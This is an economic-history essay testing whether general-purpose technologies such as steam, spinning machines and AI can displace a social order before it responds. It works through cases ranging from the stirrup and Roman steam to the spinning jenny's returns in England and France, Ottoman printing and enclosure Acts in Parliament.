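# How fast a new technology can replace a social order: the preemption hypothesis, the industrial revolution and AI

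## What the preemption hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

The preemption hypothesis claims that a general-purpose technology can displace a social order before that order adapts to it, blocks it or changes for other reasons. A social order is the lasting arrangement of who does which work, who owns the main sources of wealth and who makes the rules. In 1700 most people in Britain lived in the countryside, wealth lay chiefly in land, and landowners dominated Parliament. By 1870 the country had factories, railways and an urban majority, and manufacturers and some of their workers had the vote. The dispute is over whether machines displaced the old order before the people who benefited from it had worked out how to respond, or whether that order was already changing for other reasons and adopted the machines as it did.

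A general-purpose technology has many uses across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples, and many economists would now add AI. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition in 1995. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes its least obvious element, "innovational complementarities", which means that improvements in the basic technology make research more productive in the industries that use it. For example, a cheaper electric motor makes it worth designing a new machine tool, and the new tool increases demand for motors.

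The term "preemption hypothesis" has no settled use. In American law, preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and neither economists nor historians have a standard theory by that name. Several authors make all or part of the claim in other words. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes technology as a catalyst that rearranges economic relations or flows of information, as the printing press did in fifteenth-century Europe. It says AI may split a society into organised camps of winners and losers without redistribution, protected roles or similar measures. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts with speed, asking readers to imagine the ideas and inventions of 1925 to 2025, including penicillin and the atomic bomb, arriving within a single decade. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) presents both the case for a sharp break and the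 opposite expectation, that institutions are often slow but regulators catch up and jobs regroup around human judgment and oversight.

In *How Social Engineering Drives Technology*, Burja (2020) argues for the reverse direction of causation. He claims that a society deliberately re-engineers itself to adopt a technology, and that it needs working institutions to do so. "If anything, it is society that disrupts technology," he writes. This objection is weaker than it looks. People do plan every factory and railway, but the preemption hypothesis depends on whether those planners belong to the order that loses by them. A newcomer with a plan can dispossess an old elite as thoroughly as any unplanned process could.

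### Four claims in one

The hypothesis is hard to test as a whole because it combines four claims, and evidence can refute one without refuting the others.

| Part | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The technology spreads fast | Generations pass between a working device and common use |
| Response | It spreads faster than institutions respond | Rulers, courts or guilds block it or absorb it in time, or the old order was already dissolving |
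| Prerequisites | It does so only where certain conditions hold | Rapid displacement in a place that lacked them |
| Discontinuity | The result is a break with the past | Events continue along the earlier trend |

How fast a technology appears to spread depends on the date from which we start counting. We count from when the technology becomes available, meaning that a society could build and operate it with the knowledge, materials and skills it had. The count can therefore start from a working steam pump, but not from a drawing of a flying machine. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place. It does not measure how widely the technology is used. One engine at one mine ends the adoption lag for a whole country, even though most of that country may go without engines for another century.

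A technology's speed alone cannot show whether preemption occurred. A technology that takes eighty years to spread can still displace an order that needs a hundred to respond, and one that could spread in ten years will displace nobody if the ruling groups successfully ban it within five. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires dating both the loss of work, wealth or power and the effective response. The response is usually harder to date, because a law can have no effect for years after it is passed.

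The prerequisites also include institutional readiness, which is the degree to which laws, courts, finance and government allow people to use a new technology on a large scale. Complementary investment, another prerequisite, is the new buildings, skills, organisation and infrastructure that a technology needs before it brings benefits. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of electricity, which needed a grid and redesigned factories.

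These conditions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the hypothesis. A grid takes years to build, which gives the old order time to respond. Institutional readiness is a bigger problem, because laws and courts are themselves part of the social order. If a country had to rewrite its property law before anyone could run a factory, then the old order had begun to change on its own before the factory came, contrary to the hypothesis. A defender can reply that rulers often pass such laws without foreseeing what will follow. That seems right, since landowners can vote for a canal without intending to end their own influence. But whoever lists the prerequisites has to do so in advance. If they add an item each time a technology fails to spread, no case can ever count against the hypothesis.

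A discontinuity is a change much larger or faster than the earlier trend predicts. A claim of discontinuity needs to specify whether the change is in a machine's performance, in economic growth or in the social order, because an engine can double in efficiency while national income grows slowly. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that electricity and the internal combustion engine altered many sides of life but did not by themselves change the nature of civilisation as farming had, nor did they appear to shift measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did. So a technology can be general-purpose and spread almost everywhere without causing a discontinuity of that size. For growth, even the baseline is disputed. Past growth can be described as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady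 rate, as under farming or industry. It can also be described as hyperbolic, which means the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. On a hyperbolic trend, a steep acceleration may not be a discontinuity.

### Marx and Ogburn

The idea that technology changes first and institutions follow later is much older than the economics of general-purpose technologies. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Karl Marx distinguished the material forces of production (roughly, tools, techniques and labour) from the relations of production, which in legal terms are property relations. He argued that property relations help the productive forces grow for a time, but at a certain stage become "fetters" on them. In his account, an era of social revolution then begins, and law and politics change "sooner or later" after the economic foundation does.

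Marx therefore agrees with the hypothesis about the order of events, but he is closer to its opponents on timing. He writes in the same preface that no social order perishes until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, and that the conditions for its successor first ripen inside the old society. An order that lasts until it has used up its possibilities has not been preempted. His phrase "sooner or later" also sets no date, which makes the theory hard to disprove. His distinction between two aspects of the change is more useful for testing. He thought observers could determine the material change with the precision of natural science, and he separated it from the legal, political and religious forms in which people become conscious of the conflict and fight it out. Coal output, for example, is evidence of the material change, while speeches about coal show how people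 understood and fought over it.

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn tried to put dates on the delay, which he called cultural lag. He distinguished material culture, meaning machines, buildings and goods, from adaptive culture, meaning the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to them. The lag lasts from a change in material conditions until the adaptive culture fits them again.

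Ogburn's most careful case was industrial accidents in the United States. Before machine industry, an injured worker could sue a negligent employer, and this worked tolerably while accidents were few. As machinery spread, the courts at first made it harder for workers to win compensation. Judges in England from 1837, and in America from 1841, ruled that an employer was not liable if a fellow worker had caused the injury. No one had counted the early accidents, so Ogburn applied a death rate of about one per thousand, from 1913, to the 3.5 million men who worked in American manufacturing, transport and trade in 1870, and estimated some 3,500 deaths a year. From this he concluded that the country needed a system of workmen's compensation, with near-automatic payment for injuries, by 1850–70. Most states did not have one in force until between 1911 and 1920. He estimated that the lag was about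 half a century and that some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents from 1870 to 1910.

Statutes date the end of that interval, but its beginning depends on a judgment about when people ought to have acted, and Ogburn conceded that such judgments are often a matter of opinion. His comparison with Europe is also evidence against attributing the lag to the machines. Germany had similar factories, yet it had workers' compensation in 1884, a generation before most American states. Ogburn attributed the American delay to politics, noting that most state legislatures met only every other year and that the people who suffered the injuries did not write the laws.

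Cultural lag is a weaker claim than preemption, which requires the remedy to arrive so late that the old order has already lost its position. American law, for example, was slow to address factory accidents, but the employers, courts and legislatures were all still in place when it did.

### The stirrup

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White made a much bolder claim, that the stirrup had created feudalism. Under feudalism, a lord granted land to a warrior in return for an oath of loyalty and military service, usually on horseback. Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* lays out the chain of causes. In this account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel realized in the 730s that stirrups would brace a rider, letting him use a lance with much greater force. He shifted his army from foot to horse and, because warhorses need pasture, granted land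 to the men who would keep them. Over the next two generations, his successors spread the arrangement across much of Europe. The stirrup is an extreme case because it is not a general-purpose technology, but the claim is of the relevant kind, that a new device changed who held land and on what terms within about a lifetime.

Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied in 1963 with a joint review titled "Technical Determinism", in which Sawyer addressed the stirrup and Hilton addressed White's parallel argument about the plough. Part of their objection to the stirrup thesis was that the stirrup made new ways of fighting possible but not inevitable, so it could not by itself explain why the Franks reorganised their society. White had partly conceded this when he wrote that a new device "merely opens a door".

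That kind of objection weakens a thesis without refuting it. Hemming dates the real collapse to 1970, when D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach brought extensive evidence from the primary sources against the thesis. Pictures show no stirrups in use in the West until at least a century after the supposed revolution, according to the military historian Matthew Bennett, and Arab accounts of Martel's victory at Tours in 732 describe the Franks fighting on foot. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups but did not use them against the Normans at Hastings in 1066. Even the Norman and French cavalry of that period, which had stirrups, often seem to have thrown their lances or stabbed overhand.

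The mechanism also failed physical tests. Peter Connolly rebuilt Roman cavalry saddles from archaeological finds, and Ann Hyland, a historian and expert rider, tried one on her own horse. The saddle's four horns held a rider firmly enough to thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured lance blows and found that stirrups added less than 30 per cent to their force, whereas fifteenth-century war saddles and lance rests doubled their energy. If the smaller gain had remade European society, the larger one should have had a comparable effect, but historians don't credit it with one.

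A rival explanation is that the social order determined which weapon dominated, rather than the reverse. Stephen Morillo has argued that cavalry dominated early medieval war because weak governments could not recruit and drill good infantry, while landed families could raise their sons to fight on horseback. Causation could also run in this direction in every later case where a machine and a new elite appear together.

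White's idea is still taught, although the evidence for it has not held up. Hemming quotes a 2021 edition of an undergraduate textbook that traces a new class of full-time fighters to the stirrup. She notes that the claim that a mounted warrior needs stirrups to stay in the saddle could be tested by experiment and is false, but that the origin of feudal institutions is still an open subject of research. Lienhard reports a kinder verdict from the historian Alex Roland, who argued in 2003 that the critics had reasserted the importance of White's generalisation by challenging it so hard. That may be fair to White as a source of questions, but it is not evidence that the stirrup caused feudalism. White himself made only a modest claim for history as a guide to new technology. In a 1973 address to the American Historical Association, he said that historians cannot give specific answers about a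 present invention, because events do not repeat, but that they can point to questions its assessors would otherwise miss.

### Britain from 1700 to 1870

The same checks of date, comparison, mechanism and rival cause apply to steam and spinning machinery, for which the records are far better. But authors differ on when the industrial revolution began. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* places it between the middle of the eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, while the International Monetary Fund (2025) dates its start to the late eighteenth century. The starting date affects how fast the change appears. The first census with an urban majority came 139 years after the first practical steam engine but only 82 years after James Watt's patent, a period that a long life could span.

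In 1709 Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, instead of charcoal. By 1712 Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine. James Hargreaves devised the spinning jenny for cotton in the mid-1760s. Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769 and began his mill at Cromford in 1771, and Samuel Crompton combined the two designs in his "mule" of 1779. James Watt patented a more efficient steam engine in 1769, and the first ones entered commercial use in 1776. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, though handloom weavers remained numerous for decades. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, mostly textile workers, broke machines, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 and the Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats in Parliament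 to Manchester, Birmingham and other industrial towns, and the Factory Act of 1833 limited child labour in textile mills and provided for inspectors to enforce the limits. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain that had protected landowners' incomes. By the census of 1851, more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. In 1867 a second Reform Act gave the vote to many urban working men, and in 1870 Parliament provided for elementary schools across England and Wales.

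## Why available technologies go unused

The machines in the British chronology all found buyers, and a history built only from such machines would make displacement look almost automatic. A fair test of the preemption hypothesis also needs machines that went unused, or that one country adopted and its neighbour did not. Some societies lacked a part or a material, so the technology was not really available to them. In other places the machine worked but was unprofitable, or a ruler or guild obstructed it, and a few societies are said to have had a technology and given it up. The reason matters because a successful ban shows that the old order resisted, while we can't learn from a missing part whether it could have.

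### How long inventions wait

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of construction and technology, has tried to estimate how long inventions wait after they become possible. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), he used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier, and published the prompt and the full output for each. The answer usually depends on when the last prerequisite arrived. For the aeroplane, this was an engine with enough power for its weight, which existed by about 1880 and made flight feasible by the late 1880s, some fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

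Most of the inventions could not have come much earlier than they did. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete had the longest delays between becoming possible and being invented, followed by canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards.

These dates are judgments about what might have happened, and they depend on which prerequisites we count. If we decide that the Wrights also needed their own wind-tunnel data, the gap between when their airplane became possible and when they built it shrinks to almost nothing. Marginal Revolution notes that closer study often turns up a forgotten precursor of this kind. The sample also leaves out anything not yet invented. Still, if Potter is roughly right, long gaps between possibility and invention are unusual. Jason Crawford argues in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took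 “so long”?* that only an abnormally long gap needs explaining. Potter's dates do not measure the gap between invention and use.

### Hero's steam device and Rome

In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described the aeolipile, a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from it. The ancient historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022) that it had almost nothing in common with the engines that later mattered. It burned a lot of fuel for very little power, and its owner had to keep refilling it with cold water and reheating it. He therefore rejects the view, often repeated, that the aeolipile shows Rome missed a steam age by seventeen centuries.

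Atmospheric pressure instead powered Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712. A boiler let low-pressure steam into a cylinder while a weight on the far end of a beam pulled the piston up. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The design needed a strong, well-made cylinder, and European founders had spent three centuries learning to make them because their rulers wanted better cannon. The Romans had no cannon and no other reason to make such cylinders. Devereaux writes that even with Newcomen's drawings, they would have had to develop new techniques first or cast every part in bronze.

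A Roman engine would then have had to compete with muscle. Newcomen's engine wasted so much fuel that it made sense only where fuel cost next to nothing, which in practice meant at a coal mine. Britain had deep coal mines because it had few trees. Forest covered only about 15 per cent of England in 1000 and kept shrinking, so households turned to coal from the sixteenth century, and miners dug below the water table once they had exhausted the surface seams. Roman engineers also drained deep mines, but these were mostly for precious metals, and the owners would have had to haul in fuel. The second big use for steam engines, once later models ran more smoothly, was spinning. Roman women still spun with hand-held spindles, and Roman looms were only about a tenth as efficient as a loom with a flying shuttle, so weavers could not have used much more yarn.

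*Romae Industriae*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this account of demand. It argues that the Romans had plenty of coal and used rotary power on a large scale for grain mills, sawmills, pumps, bellows and ore hammers. That is a fair correction to any claim that only textiles could have used an engine, but it doesn't show that the Romans would have had much use for a steam engine. Newcomen's machine produced a jerky up-and-down stroke that was poorly suited to turning a millstone, and the big Roman mills already ran on falling water, which needed no fuel.

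Crawford raises a different objection in The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* He agrees that Rome was nowhere near industrialising but rejects the idea that industrialisation depended so heavily on British coal and cotton. The Romans lacked cast iron for machines, basic mechanical linkages, any concept of the experimental method, and a cheap way to spread news of a discovery. Crawford finds it implausible that the world would still be pre-industrial after a thousand years if Britain had happened to have little coal. Devereaux concedes that he cannot exclude another route to industrialisation, since only one industrial revolution began independently and it spread before a second could start.

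One case cannot settle that argument, but Devereaux and Crawford agree that Rome could not have built a useful engine, so the lack of one is no evidence that Roman society ignored or suppressed the technology. They disagree about Britain. If the conditions were as narrow as Devereaux thinks, the old order there fell because of a coincidence and might easily have lasted much longer. Crawford thinks some society was going to industrialize within a few centuries.

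### Movable type in China

Bi Sheng made movable type out of baked clay in the 1040s, about four hundred years before Gutenberg. Chinese workshops had been making paper for close to a thousand years and made it cheaply, but the script was an obstacle. A European printer could set a page from perhaps a couple of hundred different pieces of type, while a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters and had to find each one and put it back afterward. The scholar and official Shen Kuo, who recorded Bi Sheng's method, remarked that it was no help for printing two or three copies but wonderfully fast for hundreds or thousands.

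Chinese publishers also had a good alternative to movable type in woodblock printing, which was older. A carver could cut a whole page into a single block of wood, and the publisher could store the blocks and print more copies whenever buyers appeared, without tying up money in type or unsold books. Although movable type was available, publishers mostly kept using woodblocks, and they printed books in large numbers that way.

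### The spinning jenny in England, France and India

Economic historians have quantified this choice for the spinning jenny, which let one woman drive a row of spindles, at first twelve and soon twenty-four, from a single wheel. Robert Allen's *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007) examines why English spinners bought the jenny and French spinners did not. The French knew about it. John Holker, an English Catholic exile who inspected manufactures for the French crown, sent his son to Lancashire in 1771 to obtain one. Workshops in Normandy copied it, and the government promoted the copies. Yet France had only about 900 jennies in 1790, almost all in state-aided factories, while Britain reportedly had 20,070 in 1788.

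Allen treated the jenny as an investment by a woman who spun at home for piece rates, and calculated the return it would have brought her:

J = Σ (w·ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, summed over the years t = 1 to n

ΔL = Y·D·(1 − 1/P)

J is the price of the jenny, w the wage for a full day, ΔL the days of labour saved in a year, m the yearly cost of repairs and n the machine's life in years. Y is the number of days the spinner works in a year, D the share of each day she spends spinning, and P her hourly output on the jenny as a multiple of her hourly output on the wheel. The unknown is r, the rate of return that makes the two sides equal.

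In the case Allen considers most likely, the spinner works 250 days a year for 40 per cent of a full day, or the equivalent of 100 full days. The jenny triples her output, so she can make the same amount of yarn in 33 days and save 67. The machine lasts ten years, and repairs cost a tenth of its price each year. Allen took the repair figure from the Ambar Charkha, a hand-driven spinning machine that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s, because no eighteenth-century figures exist.

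| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Price in full days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Labour saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Repairs per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving per year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

An English spinner who bought the machine recovered her money in about two and a half years, while a French spinner needed almost nine, by which time the machine was nearly worn out. Other investments of the period yielded about 15 per cent. Allen compared this with the machine's return under nine combinations of working time and productivity. In England the return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent and was below 15 per cent in only one case, compared with eight in France.

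For India he found a return of −5.2 per cent in the central case and 7.3 per cent at best. These figures are much weaker because he had no Indian price for a jenny, so he estimated one from relative prices of capital, and he assumed that women spinners earned half of a male labourer's wage. There is no record that anyone in India considered the machine, so Indian spinners may have lacked knowledge of it as well as an incentive to use it.

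Allen extended the argument from use to invention. James Hargreaves seems to have spent about three years perfecting the jenny with a backer's support, and Allen puts the cost at no more than £500. The idea was simple, and the expense came from making the parts work together. Nobody had reason to pay for that work in a country where spinners would not buy the machine.

*The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, 2011) points out an odd assumption in Allen's calculation. His spinner buys a machine three times as fast as her wheel but makes no more yarn than before, so she uses the jenny only 33 days a year. The paper instead assumes that she still works 100 days a year and produces more yarn. The yearly gain before repairs is then w·Y·D·(P − 1), three times Allen's figure. The return rises to 139 per cent in England and 53.5 per cent in France, so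 on these figures French spinners were passing up an excellent investment.

Allen (2011) replied in *The Spinning Jenny* that a spinner probably had a target level of consumption and would work fewer days once she could reach it sooner. That is hard to believe of women this poor, and even a spinner who wanted more leisure could have rented the machine to a neighbour. But the criticism he was answering makes the French case more puzzling, as the critics admit. The purchase price may be part of the answer, since a family with no savings cannot easily spend more than a year's wages on a machine, however good the return. The trade also worked differently in Normandy, where spinners generally bought small lots of cotton and sold the yarn themselves. In Lancashire, manufacturers supplied the cotton and paid for the spinning.

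### What spinners earned

The other objection concerns English wages. In later work Allen argued that spinners' pay had risen steeply by the middle of the eighteenth century, which would explain why the machines appeared when they did. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, assembled more than 2,500 observations of hand spinners' pay from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century, many of them from account books. Most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day. Their pay rose by only 0.3 per cent a year, and piece rates fell once adjusted for the cost of living. According to Allen's sources, a hard-working woman spun a pound of yarn a day, but these records suggest about two and a half pounds of wool a week.

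Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, answered that the records do not show how many hours the women worked, and that much of the evidence on output came from charity schemes and spinning schools, whose workers were there because they were unproductive or still learning. He had never claimed that the typical spinner earned the full 8 pence a day; in his model she worked 40 per cent of full time and earned 3.2 pence, close to what his critics found. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, responded with over 1,500 further observations and noted that Allen had quietly dropped an earlier estimate of 12 pence a day for the years just around the inventions. They also argued that an employer who paid by the pound did not care whether a pound took one day or two, so the incentive to mechanise depended on the piece rate.

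The dispute about hours matters less than it seems for the home spinner's purchase of a jenny, because Allen's formula uses only her yearly earnings from the wheel, the daily wage multiplied by the days worked. In his central English case she earned 625 pence. Low daily pay does not by itself overturn the English half of the comparison, since a woman who made 3.5 pence a day on 250 days would have earned 875 pence and, with everything else unchanged, the jenny would have returned about 59 per cent. If she spun on only 100 days at that pay, she would have earned 350 pence and the return would have been about 12 per cent, a little below the benchmark.

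It weakens the argument about timing far more. If a pound of yarn cost employers no more in 1760 than it had a generation earlier, rising wages cannot explain why Hargreaves succeeded when he did. The comparison with France also relies on a French wage reported by a traveller, the agricultural writer Arthur Young. Humphries and Schneider observe that a proper test would need records of what French employers paid. Allen's explanation for the gap between 20,070 jennies and 900 is therefore plausible but unproved. The gap itself, between neighbouring countries that had the same machine, is much better established.

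### Ottoman printing and the stocking frame

Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by about 1500, so the Ottoman capital had presses, paper and skilled printers. But the government did not authorize printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic characters, until 1729. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* that the sultans delayed because they relied on the approval of religious scholars to make subjects more willing to pay taxes, and cheap books would have weakened the scholars' standing.

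They reject the older explanation that the Ottomans were simply conservative. The same rulers eagerly adopted gunpowder weapons, which strengthened both the army and the treasury. The printing press also met opposition in Europe, but the scribes' guild in Paris kept it out for only twenty years, and the Catholic Church opposed particular books, not the technology.

The strictness of the Ottoman prohibition is less certain. Nobody has produced the text of either decree against printing that histories often cite, from 1485 and 1515, and the historian Kathryn Schwartz has argued that the story rests largely on European writers' reports. Demand for printed books may also have been low. Ibrahim Müteferrika's press of 1729 issued only seventeen titles before it stopped work in the 1740s, fewer than one would expect if a large public had been waiting for books. Printing in Arabic script also required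 more kinds of type, because the letters change shape with their position in a word.

Despite those doubts, this is the best case here of an old order holding off an available technology for a very long time. The way it ended also bears on the preemption hypothesis. According to Coşgel and colleagues, the political order shifted first, and the sultans relaxed their policy on the press once they had found other sources of legitimacy and needed the scholars less.

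The stocking frame is the standard English example of a blocked machine, but it is a poor one. William Lee, a Nottinghamshire clergyman, devised it in 1589 to knit stockings. According to a story written down long afterwards, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because the machine would take work from her poor subjects. But a patent is a monopoly, so refusing one would have left everyone free to build the machine. Lee moved to France, where he died in poverty, and his brother brought frames back to England. By 1657 there were enough framework knitters to obtain a charter for their own company. In 1671 the scientist Robert Boyle mentioned silk stockings "woven by an Engine" as a familiar sight, in a passage that Allen's paper on the jenny uses as its epigraph.

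Hargreaves was treated worse than Lee. Neighbours broke into his house and smashed his jenny, a mob attacked his next premises, and his lawyer told him that his patent would not stand up in court. The jenny still spread across north-western England within twenty years. Angry workers could drive an inventor from town to town, but unlike the sultans they had no authority over the whole market.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

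Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan later retreated from guns deliberately. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, brought gunmaking under central control and let it dwindle, partly because the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman.

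Specialists in Japanese history, including Conrad Totman, were unpersuaded. Japan fought hardly any battles for more than two centuries after 1615, and armies with nobody to fight seldom buy new weapons. Regional lords still kept guns in their armouries throughout this period. David Howell later described how common firearms were in the countryside, where farmers used them to hunt and to drive boar and deer from their crops.

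So Japan did not give up the gun, though it largely stopped improving it, and its smiths went on making matchlocks long after European armies had moved to flintlocks. The sequence of events also weakens Perrin's reading. The Tokugawa order came about partly because guns had helped a few warlords defeat the rest and unify the country, and the winners then restricted guns.

### Lists of restraint

People still discuss Perrin's story largely because they want to know whether a society can turn down a powerful technology. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, and the research group AI Impacts have both looked for other examples, which AI Impacts calls "resisted technological temptations". The usual objection is that many supposed acts of restraint were only decisions to avoid a bad investment. A case counts as restraint only if somebody stood to gain by going ahead with the technology.

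By that standard the record is mixed. From 1957 to 1977 the United States explored the use of nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas. The public disliked the idea, but the programme would probably have ended even without opposition, because the gas came out radioactive and the savings never materialised. Sweden is a stronger example. It had reactors, engineers and a serious weapons project, and it faced a nuclear-armed power across the Baltic, yet it gave up the bomb in the 1960s. But a major reason was that the bomb would have taken resources from its conventional forces. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine is perhaps a stronger example still. The technique is old and cheap, and it might have produced answers sooner in 2020, but most countries held back for ethical reasons.

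Following Allen's method, one could sort such lists by first estimating what each technology was worth to its potential users, and only then asking who refused it and why. Without that estimate, a list of restraint will include many cases like the canals.

### Song China's iron industry

None of these explanations fits the iron industry of Song China (960–1279) well. In the 1960s the historian Robert Hartwell estimated from tax records that it produced about 125,000 tons in 1078, roughly as much as Britain made in the 1790s. Furnaces in the north burned coke some six centuries before Abraham Darby did. Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, has argued that the tax records cannot support such a precise figure, though he doesn't doubt that the industry was very large.

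Here the technology was available, and people used it on a large scale. Private ironmasters made money from it, and the government, which wanted iron for weapons and tools, did not block them. Yet landowners and the officials who had passed the state examinations kept their social position, and no industrial revolution followed.

Conquest is the most familiar explanation. In 1127 Jurchen armies from the north-east captured the capital, Kaifeng, which had been the industry's main market. That may explain the decline, but not why the preceding century of growth produced no engine. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the coal lay mainly in the dry north-west, where miners feared fire more than flooding and so had little need for pumps. If Devereaux is right about Newcomen, Song China had the fuel but not the drainage problem that the first engine was used to solve.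 Coke also supplied only heat, while muscle and water still powered the bellows, carts and tools.

The Song case is also awkward for Crawford. Song China had much of what he finds missing in Rome, including cast iron, paper, printing, large markets and paper money. He could answer that it still lacked experimental science, or that invasion cut the process short, and either may be true. The one other Chinese machine that might have started such a process, a device for spinning hemp, appeared in the thirteenth century and then fell out of use. Allen suspects it was unprofitable because labour was so cheap, but he gives no calculation for China.

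### What a working device predicts

A technology's invention date is a poor guide to when it will threaten anyone. The spinning jenny spread quickly in Lancashire but made little headway in Normandy. The printing press reached readers of French within decades, but took almost three centuries to reach readers of Turkish. A better forecast would be based on how well the first version works, who would pay for it at local prices, and whether anyone with authority over the whole market wants to stop them.

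This makes the preemption hypothesis more conditional, though most cases of unused technology are not evidence against it. Rome had no usable engine to respond to, and the French mostly chose not to buy spinning machines rather than acting to protect hand spinning. Only cases where a technology was blocked test whether an old order can respond in time. Of those examined here, only the Ottoman case shows a delay long enough to matter.

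A machine that goes unused can still lead to one that displaces the old order. Hand spinning in France survived the jenny, which was going unsold there in 1790, but this did not make the trade secure. British firms spent seventy years improving the spinning mule, a descendant of the jenny, and Allen notes that by 1850 many countries could install it profitably.

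## The laws and institutions a new technology needs

Even a profitable spinning mule needed a site, a route to market, funding and protection from the workers it would replace. In eighteenth-century Britain, each of these needs raised a legal problem. Many landowners had no right to grant a long lease on the site. A parish could not charge tolls to pay for a better road, and nobody could dig a canal across a neighbour's field without permission. Large groups of investors had no simple legal form for pooling their money, and a crowd could wreck a mill long before soldiers arrived.

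### How Parliament overrode property rights

Many estates were under strict settlement, which gave the current owner the land for life but obliged him to pass it on intact. He could seldom sell or mortgage it, and his heirs could sue him if he opened a mine or felled the trees. At their peak, settlements covered at least a quarter of the land in England and perhaps as much as three-quarters (Bogart and Richardson 2010, *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain*). About a quarter of the arable land lay in open-field villages, where families farmed scattered strips and shared the pasture, so anyone who wanted to try a new crop needed the neighbours to agree.

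An Act of Parliament could set these rules aside for one family or one place. In 1741, for example, an estate Act allowed the Earl of Carlisle to lease out coal mines on his settled land in Northumberland for up to 99 years. An enclosure Act appointed commissioners to survey a village, hear everyone's claims and replace the shared fields with separate private holdings. For roads and waterways, Parliament created new bodies. A turnpike trust could collect tolls and borrow against them, and a canal company could also sell shares. Both could buy the land they needed, and if an owner demanded too much, a commission could set a fair price and compel him to sell.

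The procedure began with a petition. A committee of members who knew the district examined it, both Houses debated the bill, and opponents could testify or propose amendments. For an enclosure, the petitioners typically needed the support of the owners of four-fifths of the property. The threshold fell from unanimity to 90 per cent in the 1740s and 75 per cent later in the century, according to Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*. Because Parliament weighed consent by the value of the land, a few large owners could outvote a village of cottagers. The article is favourable to the system, but it reports that some of those cottagers lost their grazing without adequate compensation.

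Bogart and Richardson tested whether Parliament kept up with demand for new Acts. They compared yearly changes in the number of Acts between 1705 and 1830 with changes in interest rates and foreign trade, since cheap credit and busy trade made it more profitable to build a road or lease out land. Acts to sell or lease settled land became more common in the two years after real interest rates fell. Acts on marriage and naturalisation, which went through the same procedure but did not affect land, did not. To check that trade was driving the Acts and not the reverse, they used tree rings as a record of growing conditions, which affected trade but which no Act could change, and the main results held. This is good evidence that Parliament responded to petitioners, though these were people with property and money for lawyers.

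### Acts before and after 1688

In 1688 William of Orange, the Dutch head of state, invaded England at the invitation of seven leading aristocrats, and King James II fled. In the settlement that followed, known as the Glorious Revolution, Parliament secured control of taxation and began to meet every year. *Property Rights, Public Goods, and Economic Development in England* (Bogart and Richardson, 2006) counted the Acts of all kinds that Parliament passed.

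| Period | Average number of Acts per year |
|---|---|
| 1500–1688 | 14 |
| 1689–1719 | 66 |
| 1750–1780 | 169 |
| Early 1800s | nearly 400 |

Most of the growth came from Acts on estates, enclosures and local bodies such as turnpike trusts. Works in Progress counts 3,682 enclosure Acts between 1600 and 1815, almost all after 1688, and 3,233 estate Acts between 1689 and 1830. It argues that the Glorious Revolution created the conditions for the industrial revolution by letting landowners reorganize property rights that were too strong and too rigid. Elsewhere in Europe, distrustful landowners resisted monarchs who attempted similar reforms. In 1776, for instance, the Parlement of Paris, a court of privileged judges, refused to register the French minister Turgot's reforms.

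The figures support a weaker version of this claim. Before 1688 an average session of Parliament lasted 57 working days and produced about 25 Acts. In the decades afterwards sessions lasted more than 100 days and produced 50 to 75 Acts, so much of the early increase came from longer and more regular sittings. Parliament had also authorised its first turnpike in 1663, under the old monarchy. Enclosure Acts did not become common until about 1760, but only a quarter of the arable land was still in open-field villages in 1700, so farmers must already have been working most arable land without shared fields.

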